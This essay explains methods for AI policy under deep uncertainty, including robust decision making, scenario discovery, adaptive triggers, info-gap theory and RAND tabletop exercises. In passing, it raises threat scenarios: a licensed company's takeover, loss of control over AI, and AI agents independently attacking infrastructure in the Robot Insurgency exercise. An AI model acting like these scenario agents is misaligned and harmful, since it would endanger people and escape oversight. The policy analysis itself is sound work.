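Another reply is that cluelessness can't change what anyone should do. If the argument for cluelessness is wrong, a person should take the action she thinks best, and if it is right, no other action is better, so she may as well take that one anyway. This reply holds only if the total good is all she cares about. DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't affect honesty, compassion and other values, and these could favour a different action when impartial reasons don't favour any. For the same reason, the argument matters more to a campaigner who appeals to the whole long-run future than to a minister who is responsible for her own citizens.

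### Sure loss and paralysis

Some critics think imprecise credences should not be allowed, because a person who has them can lose for certain. Under the maximality rule, the official may choose either Accelerate or Balanced on her original table. Suppose she holds Accelerate with a small bonus worth 0.1. She may swap it for Balanced, since neither is better on both sets of credences, and then swap Balanced for Accelerate without the bonus. These two permissible choices leave her worse off by 0.1 in every future. Someone with a single probability function would never do this, and neither would someone who followed maxmin expected utility, which ranks Balanced above Accelerate with or without the bonus.

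Imprecise credences can also lead a person to pass up a guaranteed gain, and the philosopher Adam Elga has used this problem to argue for precise ones. Suppose the official's credence that a law will survive the next election ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays her £15 if it survives and costs her £10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they pay £5 whatever happens. But the expected value of each bet alone ranges from −£5 to £10, so maximality permits her to refuse both, and maxmin expected utility requires her to refuse each if she considers it separately. With a precise credence she would always take at least one, because the first is worth taking if her credence is above 0.4 and the second if it is below 0.6.

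If she knows that both bets are coming, she can avoid the problem by evaluating them as a pair, which is worth £5 on every function. She can avoid the loss from swapping by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up. Critics object that this lets the past affect her choice, when only what she can still get should matter. DiGiovanni calls that assumption decision-tree separability and finds it less plausible than the premise it is meant to defeat. Whether sure loss refutes imprecise credences depends largely on this assumption. It is hard to see why a government that keeps records should have to ignore them. The sure-loss objection therefore shows that imprecise credences need a policy for sequences of choices, but not that they are irrational.

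Lewis and Carl Shulman object on more practical grounds that people who use precise numbers make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular, because an average over past decisions is itself a precise probability distribution. The objection is still somewhat persuasive for questions on which forecasts can be scored, and an official would be foolish to replace a well-tested 20% with "somewhere between 5% and 50%". It is less persuasive for AGI, because few predictions about it have resolved.

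The worry about paralysis is that a wide enough set of credences permits every option. Some sets still rule options out, as the official's two functions ruled out Slow down before she thought of the takeover, and she could have acted on that without choosing between them. But the set needs boundaries, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the range for her credence in danger should stop at 0.5 or 0.55. Mogensen mentions a fuzzy set, to which functions belong by degrees, but someone would still have to choose the degrees. Probabilities can guide her when every set she finds reasonable supports the same choice. When the sets support different choices, stating them at least shows her which disagreement matters.

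If the official can't rank the policies, she may leave the present one in place. Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favor the present policy, because the results of a familiar course seem less ambiguous than those of a new one. He added that this confidence may come from "ignoring some treacherous possibilities". Letting AI companies carry on as they are would also have unfamiliar results, since the systems they build next year will differ from any she has seen.

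## How does robust decision making choose a policy without a forecast?

The rules the official has tried so far pick one of her three policies as it stands. She could instead use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, to find out where a policy fails and change it. Analysts simulate a plan that someone already favours in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. Then they revise the plan and test it again. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. The parties don't have to agree beforehand on which future is likely, but they do have to agree on what counts as failure, or repeat the analysis for each view of it.

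### Running a plan through many futures

The work starts with four lists, which analysts label X, L, R and M. X covers the important uncertainties that the decision-makers don't control, and L covers the levers they do. R covers the relationships, usually a computer model, that determine how a policy would turn out in a given future. M covers the measures of success. For the official's licensing law, X might include how fast AI capabilities grow, how much of the growth comes from giant training runs, how many other states require licences, and how often thieves copy a model. Her levers are the size at which a model needs a licence, the number of inspectors and the penalties. She might measure the damage from misuse and the cost to companies.

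Robust decision making relies on models whose predictions nobody trusts. Staff at RAND argued about whether such models were useful in 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands and a British task force set out on the long voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces would fight, so sceptics challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, and the sceptics asked what use that insight was if the models couldn't predict. Steven Bankes, one of the method's founders, later answered that a model can be useful for working out what follows from each set of assumptions, without treating any one set as true. It can then show that a plan fails under assumptions nobody can rule out, which the plan's owners should want to know.

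Each run of the model combines one policy with one value for every uncertainty. An early RAND study of climate policy used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and the two together. The analysts kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, then searched for the most varied set of them. This gave them 1,611 futures that fitted the past equally well but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions in the middle of this century. The analysts found that using taxes and subsidies together was the robust choice.

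Analysts then score every run by checking whether the policy meets a fixed goal or whether its regret stays below a limit. They count the futures in which each policy passes, whereas minimax regret uses only the worst case. The official's original table has only three futures, but it is enough to show how the count works.

| Test | Accelerate | Balanced | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
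| Score of at least 8 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Regret of at most 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Regret of at most 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Balanced is the robust policy if the official needs a score of 5, but the worst of the three if she needs 8. So she has to decide what score is good enough before she sees the results. Otherwise she could pick the score that favours the policy she already likes.

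### Finding what the failures have in common

Suppose the licensing law misses its goal in 200 of 1,000 runs. A list of 200 failures is of little use to the official, who wants to know what to watch for. Scenario discovery is a set of statistical techniques for describing the failures in a few words. An algorithm looks for a "box", meaning a range of values on a small number of uncertainties, such as "capabilities double in under six months, and less than half of the gains come from giant training runs". Two measures show how good the description is:

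coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are failures, and a box contains 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. The box's coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or about 83%. Only 20% of all runs are failures, so the two conditions that define the box are very informative. They don't separate failures from successes perfectly, because 50 failures fall outside the box and the law works in 30 of the runs inside it.

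A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, begins with a box around all the runs and repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal raises the density most. Density rises as the box shrinks, but coverage falls. A box of 400 runs with 190 failures would have a coverage of 95% but a density of 47.5%, so the law would work in most of the futures it describes. A box of 60 runs with 58 failures would have a density of 97% but a coverage of 29%. The analysts choose a box in between, and they prefer one with few conditions, because an official can monitor two conditions but probably not nine.

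### A water plan in Southern California

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a complete application. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a region of Southern California that was changing quickly from farmland to cities. Its 2005 plan aimed to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess the plan.

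RAND built a model of the region's water system and used it to simulate the plan to 2030 in 200 cases. The cases differed in the future climate, the agency's success in meeting its recycling and groundwater targets, the price of imported water and the use of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

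Three of the six uncertain quantities in the analysis together explained the plan's failures. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain that seeps into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one of these doesn't happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

The agency's managers then asked what they had to do immediately and what could wait. RAND compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans, in which the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a preset threshold.

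| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed | About 120 |
| 2005 plan, checked and updated | About 30 |
| Updated plan with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years | 25 |
| 2005 plan, fixed, with every near-term improvement | Almost none |

The agency chose the plan with 25 high-cost cases. The plan with almost none would have been the hardest to carry out. RAND had ranked the plans by difficulty because it lacked good data on their cost. By these rounded counts, checking and updating removed about 90 failures, while the extra recycling and storage removed about five more. The result therefore depends heavily on the agency carrying out the checks and acting on them, an assumption built into the model.

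Nobody had estimated how likely the cases were, so the count of 120 failures does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The agency could still act on the count. Lempert and colleagues report that the revised plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is RAND's account of its own work, but it is plausible, since a sceptic who expects normal rainfall loses little by agreeing to check the supply every five years.

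### Plans that change on a signal

A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a plan's assumptions are failing and the plan should change. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which the change begins. In the water plan, the signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand, and the trigger was the preset threshold.

That plan had a basic schedule with corrections attached. In Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed for water management in the Netherlands, the whole plan is instead a sequence of actions. Planners first work out each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. They then draw a map, like a metro map, showing which other actions they could switch to at that point and which early choices would close off later ones. The official might start by licensing large training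 runs, which works while most gains come from them. If the gains start to come from running many copies of existing models, she could switch to licensing large data centres, or to an international agreement. The agreement would take years to negotiate, so she would have to begin talks while the first policy was still working.

A trigger therefore has to come earlier than the tipping point, by the time it takes to put the next action in place:

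trigger = tipping point / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose the signpost grows exponentially. For example, licensing might stop working once AI systems can complete software projects that take a person 80 hours, and a new law might take two years to pass. If the length of project that systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, so the official must start on the new law when systems can complete projects of 80/64 hours, or 75 minutes. If it doubles every eight months, she can wait until they manage ten hours. An adaptive plan still requires some forecasting, since the trigger depends on how fast the systems improve. But the official can use the earlier trigger, and if the doubling time turns out to be eight months, she will have started two years sooner than necessary.

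Water planners have an easier task, because aquifers change slowly and no one disputes how to measure a shortage. For AI, Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reassess their assumptions when systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. They advise against letting these signs trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed milestones such as professional exams, and none of these changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance when a system reaches them.

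This may be a reason for stricter triggers, because the official's successor could use the same excuses to do nothing after a reassessment. But a strict trigger doesn't bind anyone who can rewrite it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points to "if-then commitments", in which AI companies promise safety measures once their models reach certain capabilities. The companies' thresholds differ, outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do.

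### Robust policies for AI

Sarma and colleagues divide AI policies by whether they depend on when AGI arrives. They consider some investments worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technical approach. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines. Aggressive near-term safety requirements depend on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it not being close.

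They also time each response to suit its field. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells access to it. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Help for workers can follow observed job losses and wage changes, but benefit systems and retraining programmes need years of legislation, so governments would have to build them beforehand.

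This division helps an official decide where to start, but it rests on judgement rather than model runs. The robust investments are mostly ways of learning and coordinating, so the list doesn't settle her hardest question, whether to restrict companies now. The investments also aren't robust across every timeline. Sarma and colleagues concede that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2026–2029, and that many of the preparations might not be ready in time if those leaders are right.

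Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in whichever crisis occurs. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The team collected scenarios of four types, so that governments would not prepare for only one expected crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each type, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. They then rated government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, in each scenario. They judged whether the capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also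 scored how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

The resulting table can be used with several decision rules. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm. Another counts only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except this last rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%.

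If the ranking is reliable, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The pilot is too small to establish that reliability. It covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, all by the research team, which calls the ranking tentative. The proposal also sets no triggers, so it can help a government decide what to have ready but not when to pay for it.

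### Has anyone run the full method on AI policy?

A 2026 proposal to AI governance think tanks calls for an open-source model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, so that each organisation could adapt it and test its own plans. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Several studies contain parts of what such a model would need.

The closest work is *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which searches for combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism caused by generative AI. For political manipulation alone there are 31 possible measures, which make about two billion combinations. A genetic algorithm searches these by repeatedly keeping and recombining the best candidates. A language model rewrites three short stories about each harm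 as if a given combination were in force, and another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, scores how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. The total score also includes cost and how much the public wants each measure. The search covers a very large number of policies but only three futures for each harm, and the scores measure how much people would think the harm had fallen. A robust decision analysis would also have to vary the futures and identify where the winning combinations fail.

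*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) models a race in which developers can be safe or take risks, and shows how often they take risks as the speed of development and the chance of disaster change. In some of these futures, developers take risks even though everyone would be better off if they were safe, so regulation could help. But in some short races, punishing all risk-taking can do more harm than good. These are the kind of conditional results the official wants, though the model is far simpler than an AI industry. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sketches a richer simulation, in which companies and other actors adapt to rules. It would be used to look for policies that strengthen or undermine one another.

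A richer model is also harder to check. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people or institutions. Fifteen of them checked their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked plausible. GPS-Bench instead compares simulations with public records, using 1,233 laws and other policy instruments and 679 policy cases that human annotators coded for who was affected and how. A model learns from policies before 2024, and the researchers test it on later ones. The benchmark tests prediction, which robust decision making is supposed to do without. It would still help the official to know that the model behind her 1,000 runs had got past policies roughly right, although no past policy can show how the model would behave after AGI.

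As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that takes AI policies through the whole cycle of testing them against many sampled futures, identifying the conditions under which they fail, and revising them. The reason may be partly non-technical. According to *WhatIf* (2026), software for planning under deep uncertainty has often found few users because it didn't fit the way experts reason in practice.

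### Do probabilities come back in with the sample?

Counting the futures in which a policy passes gives every sampled future the same weight. Suppose the official's 900 runs contain 300 versions each of her slow, safe and dangerous futures, and she needs a score of 6. Accelerate then passes in 600 runs and Slow down in 300. If an analyst finds the dangerous future more interesting and includes 600 versions of it, with 150 of each of the others, the ranking reverses. Accelerate passes in 300 runs and Slow down in 600, although the policies are the same and nobody has mentioned a probability.

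The analyst can't avoid this by spreading the sample evenly, because there is more than one way to spread it evenly. Suppose everyone agrees that AI capabilities could double in anything from 2 to 14 months. If the analyst spaces the doubling times evenly, 12.5% of runs have a doubling time below 3.5 months. If she spaces the number of doublings per year evenly, half do. Mengesha and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own proposal: without weights, the choice of scenarios acts as a weighting, and adding weights brings back the need to predict. They mention an American list of emergency capabilities that was skewed because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it were about terrorism.

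Defenders of the method can reply that its main result is the conditions under which a policy fails, not the count. Those conditions depend on the model, not on how many runs the analyst devoted to them. A larger share of dangerous futures would change the coverage and density of a box, but the law would still fail at the same doubling times. Once the official knows the conditions, she can ask how likely they would have to be for another policy to be better. For her original table, the answer was a credence in danger above one third, if the two harmless futures are equally likely. She then needs to know only whether her credence is above one third.

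RAND's analysis of terrorism insurance used probabilities in this way. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. Lempert and colleagues describe how analysts varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most to whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay. The guarantee saved money over a very wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that it would cost money because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured. Almost any other assumption about payment would have reversed their conclusion. Policymakers could therefore judge whether the guarantee would save money without forecasting how much Congress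 would pay, as long as they had reason to doubt that it would pay nothing.

When the relevant probability is close to the threshold, or the parties' estimates fall on different sides of it, the official still faces the disagreement she started with, as she does with estimates of AI catastrophe.

### Measuring robustness from a best guess

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures robustness without counting futures. It starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a policy stops being good enough:

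robustness(q) = max { h ≥ 0 : r(q, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(h, û) }

Here *q* is the policy, *u* is the uncertain quantity, and *û* is the best estimate of it. *U(h, û)* is the set of values within *h* of the estimate, *r* is how well the policy does, and *r\** is the lowest acceptable result. The policy with the largest *h* is the most robust.

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in optimisation, objects that info-gap theory searches only near the best guess, which may be very wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose the official's best estimate is that 80% of AI's gains come from giant training runs. One law works whenever the true share is at least 60%. Another works at every share except those between 65% and 70%. The first has a robustness of 20 percentage points and the second only 10, so info-gap theory favours the first, even though the first fails over 60% of the possible range and the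 second fails over only 5%. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a version of maximin applied only near the estimate.

As Ben-Haim's supporters can point out, *h* has no upper limit, so the search continues outwards until the policy first fails. It ignores whatever lies beyond that failure. The objection matters less when a policy simply gets worse as the estimate gets worse, because then the policy wouldn't succeed anywhere beyond the first failure. This may be why comparisons of info-gap theory with robust decision making have found fairly similar but not identical results. Searching the whole range is safer for AI, where there is hardly an agreed estimate to start from.

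### Is good enough a reasonable standard?

RAND's researchers often say that their method helps people see a decision clearly but doesn't make it for them. They also recommend choosing a policy that is good enough in as many futures as possible rather than one that is best on a single forecast. Philosophers call this robust satisficing. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined whether it is defensible as a norm of rational choice, and they draw part of the case for it from voting theory.

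If we choose the policy that is best in the most futures, similar policies can split the count, as similar candidates split a vote. Suppose Accelerate is best in 550 of 1,000 futures and Slow down is best in 450, so Accelerate is chosen. If someone then proposes a slightly different version of Accelerate, the two versions might be best in 280 and 270 futures, and Slow down would be chosen with 450. Counting the futures in which each policy is good enough avoids this problem, because adding the new version doesn't lower the old one's count.

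A defender of expected utility can reply that the rule is expected utility in disguise. The share of *N* futures in which policy *a* reaches the standard *t* is

share(a) = (1/N) × [ number of futures s in which u(a, s) ≥ t ]

The share of futures in which a policy succeeds equals its expected utility if each of the *N* futures has a probability of 1/*N*, success is worth 1 and any failure is worth 0. Both assumptions look hard to defend. The equal probabilities come from the sample, and the scale ignores how bad a failure is. Suppose that, across 1,000 futures, one policy succeeds in 850 and leads to catastrophe in 150, while another succeeds in 800 and narrowly misses its goal in 200. Robust satisficing favours the first. Few people would choose it unless they thought the catastrophic futures extremely unlikely, which is a judgement of probability.

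Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously the suspicion that the norm is plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities. Some comparisons don't depend on probabilities. With a required score of 5, Balanced succeeds in every future in which Accelerate or Slow down succeeds, and in others too, so it is the best choice however the official weights the three futures. This is no longer true when she adds the takeover by a licensed company, because Balanced succeeds in the slow, safe and dangerous futures, while Slow down succeeds in the dangerous one and the takeover. To prefer Balanced because it succeeds in three futures rather than two, she has to assume something about how much each future counts. RAND's analysts sometimes count probability functions instead of futures, and choose the policy that does well on most of them, but then someone has to decide how to sample the functions.

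Mogensen and Thorstad also discuss why anyone should settle for good enough. If a small change to Balanced would raise its score by 1 in every future, both versions may pass in the same futures, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the better one. Breaking ties by score would solve this, but a critic may still prefer a rule such as maxmin expected utility, which accounts for uncertainty without a cut-off. A cut-off makes most sense when it marks a real difference between outcomes. For a water agency, failing to supply its customers is a different kind of event from having a slightly smaller surplus. A cut-off also prevents small differences between scores from deciding the choice when the model is too crude to support them. In AI policy, failures range from a wasted inspection budget to human extinction, so a single cut-off would hide most of what people disagree about. The official would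 do better to set at least two standards, one for acceptable results and one for disasters.

### Missing futures and missing options

If the official's model has no variable for who holds political power, a computer can run it a million times without producing the takeover. This can be easy to forget when there are many runs. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) accepts that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, and recommends using several models, involving many participants and continuing to learn.

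A well-chosen signpost also gives some protection against futures that nobody has listed. The water agency's signpost was the gap between supply and demand, which would widen after an earthquake or a lawsuit as well as after a drought, so the agency could notice the effect without having imagined the cause. Similarly, the official might monitor how many powerful models her inspectors can't account for, or how much of the market one company controls, as well as the pace of progress, which her model assumes to be the danger. Such a signpost works if the effect appears gradually, someone can measure it, and there is still time to respond. A takeover that one company prepared in secret might meet none of these conditions.

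Sometimes the analysis shows that no policy is robust. If the official includes the takeover and requires a score of 5, each of her three policies falls short in at least one future. She could lower her standard to 3, which Slow down meets in every future. Or she could look for a new policy, which the method is designed to help her do. If licences came with a rule that no company may hold the only powerful models, Balanced might do much better in the takeover and only slightly worse in the other futures.

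Some choices can't be designed this way. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't recall them if a signpost later shows that the model is dangerous. Waiting keeps the option open, and it is the robust choice if the delay does little harm. But waiting may achieve nothing if a rival would publish a similar model next month, so the company has to judge how likely the rival is to do that.

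## What do scenarios add, and should they carry probabilities?

The official's colleague didn't use a computer to come up with the takeover by a licensed company, but thought about who would gain from a licence. Scenario planners work in much the same way. Instead of starting from thousands of computer runs, as scenario discovery does, they write a few scenarios by hand, each a coherent description of one possible future, and ask how a plan would do in each. A scenario needn't be a prediction, and many planners refuse to say how likely theirs are.

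### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. He wrote out how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, to make officials consider events they preferred not to think about. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

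Pierre Wack, a planner at Royal Dutch/Shell, told the method's best-known success story in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In the early 1970s, oil companies expected demand to keep growing at fairly stable prices. Wack's team asked what that would require and concluded that it would take three miracles at once. Companies would have to find and develop new fields extremely fast. Exporting countries, even those already earning more than they could spend, would have to pump as much as buyers wanted. And no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there was almost no spare capacity. In 1972 the team showed managers this future alongside others in which exporters held back oil and the price jumped. In October 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab exporters cut production, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

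Wack claims that Shell's managers understood the crisis sooner than their rivals because they had already thought it through, and that they were quicker to cut back plans for new refineries. The claim is plausible but thinly supported. Wack ran the exercise himself and was writing more than a decade later about one company in one crisis. Shell also differed from its rivals in other ways, such as how much freedom it gave local managers. Wack himself says that at most about a third of the company's main decision centres had been acting on the scenarios before the crisis. His account is better evidence that some managers took the warning seriously than that scenarios made Shell richer.

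Wack didn't attach a probability to any of his scenarios. But when he told managers that the future they expected needed three miracles, he was telling them it was very unlikely, and that was probably what persuaded those who changed their plans.

### Crossing two uncertainties

Most workshops now follow a method that Peter Schwartz, a former head of Shell's scenario team, popularised in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). The planners start with a decision, such as whether companies should need a licence to train a large AI model. They list the forces outside the decision-maker's control that could affect it, and rank them by importance and uncertainty. Forces that are important but nearly certain go into every scenario. The two that are very important and very uncertain become the axes of a grid.

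The official might build her scenarios around the speed of AI progress and the number of organisations at the frontier. The cells below show her first thoughts about licensing in each scenario.

| | One organisation far ahead | Many close competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | Inspectors can watch one company closely, but it may come to write its own rules | Small developers and copied models escape the law |
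| Fast progress | Inspectors depend on the company to tell them what its models can do, and it may become too powerful to refuse | Delays for licences push training abroad or make companies cut corners |

The planners then write a story for each cell, with dates, actors and causes. This step takes most of the effort, and it is where they tend to notice new dangers. For example, a planner who has to explain, year by year, how a single company gets far ahead will eventually have to decide what that company does with its lead. Finally, the official tests her law in each story, changes it where it fails, and chooses signposts she can use to tell which story the world is starting to resemble.

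The grid is easy to remember, but two axes leave out a lot. For example, none of the four scenarios includes the theft of a model unless a writer happens to think of it. Adding theft as a third axis would double the number of scenarios to eight, and nine axes would produce 512.

### How AI scenario sets are built

*The future of AI* (July 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses almost the same two axes to present five scenarios. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few companies control capable AI agents that still need human oversight. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete through state-backed projects. In Take-off, AI systems automate AI research until they produce superintelligence. Each scenario has two endings.

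The Centre for Future Generations added the axes last, as a guide for readers. It built the scenarios using a technique called morphological analysis, starting with 25 factors that could change major decisions and keeping nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The team went through the 512 combinations of answers, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten narratives. Twenty outside experts, none of them directly from industry, then commented on drafts. Some objected that an arms race would not necessarily end in open conflict, so the team added an ending in which the rivalry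 continues.

Much of the procedure depends on judgement. The Centre describes four rules for discarding combinations, for example that there is no arms race without automated AI research. Applying those rules to all 512 combinations would leave 210. The team got from there to ten mostly by choosing the stories it considered most useful to policymakers. One of the four rules removes futures in which very powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The Centre says it left these out because misuse matters more to policy, not because they are unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but it means that how often open models turn out badly across the set reflects an editorial decision and is not evidence of how likely that outcome is.

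An official can still learn from the details of a story without asking how likely it is. In one ending of Plateau, a company publishes a powerful model's weights in late 2027, with protections meant to stop anyone retraining it for crime. A research collective breaks the protections that December, and criminals start using uncensored copies. Governments ban the publication of such models only after the copies have spread. The official's law might well have licensed this company, which took more care than most. The story suggests that her law should cover publication as well as training.

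*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios. The office's original set, from 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by testing each outcome against the others, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. Its scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030, to Take-Off, in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

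*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND, 2025) describes eight scenarios for how AGI might change the balance of power. These are meant to make policymakers think harder about how their own decisions affect the way the technology develops, whereas the British scenarios are a fixed background for testing a policy.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Reading a scenario is easier than having to act in one. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND reported that his team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, covering nine AGI-related crises and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours role-playing a meeting of the US National Security Council. They discuss a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and recommend what the president should do.

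*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should prepare for a further move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly do all of these at once. Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. For everything else, they wanted a faster way to find out who did it. In the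 second half of the scenario, they learned that AI agents were responsible, but the scenario's writers chose that answer, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is.

The exercises also show how much people's recommendations depend on their prior beliefs. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six exercises using a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have got there first. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Working through the same scenario didn't settle their disagreement about the danger of AI or about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

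RAND has since extended the series. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Better biological surveillance and early warning emerged as the most urgent need. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploit a government-backed AI model.

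These are records of what participants asked for during exercises, and the participants were not always the people who would make the real decisions. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nobody has yet compared how officials who took part and officials who didn't handle a real AI crisis. Still, if successive groups find that they have no plan for shutting down infected machines, a government can check whether it has one without waiting for that comparison.

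### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario planning usually starts with possible futures and then introduces a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends starting with the plan. Someone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. Being unable to write one is a serious mark against the proposal, but writing one is only a first test and isn't enough to justify adopting the policy.

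Some proposals, such as a call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI", sound attractive but turn out to have little content when their proponents have to write down who builds what, and where. Others leave out what happens next. Someone who plans to beat China to AGI by a year needs to say what the United States would do during that year. Someone who proposes retraining office workers for new jobs, as governments did after earlier waves of automation, has to explain why AI systems that can do any office job wouldn't soon be doing the new ones too.

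The group caught one of its own mistakes this way. While drafting a scenario of what the US government should do, its members wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best programmers. They realised that neither side could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added an earlier crash programme to build that technology, and developing it became a higher priority in the policies they recommend today.

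At each step the writer is also supposed to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A country that signs a pause while racing for AGI will probably look for ways around it, and a story where it doesn't should explain why. One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or on a whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. A plan that works only if a major actor goes against its own incentives should count as somewhat less credible, but its author can still defend it by arguing that the actor will behave that way.

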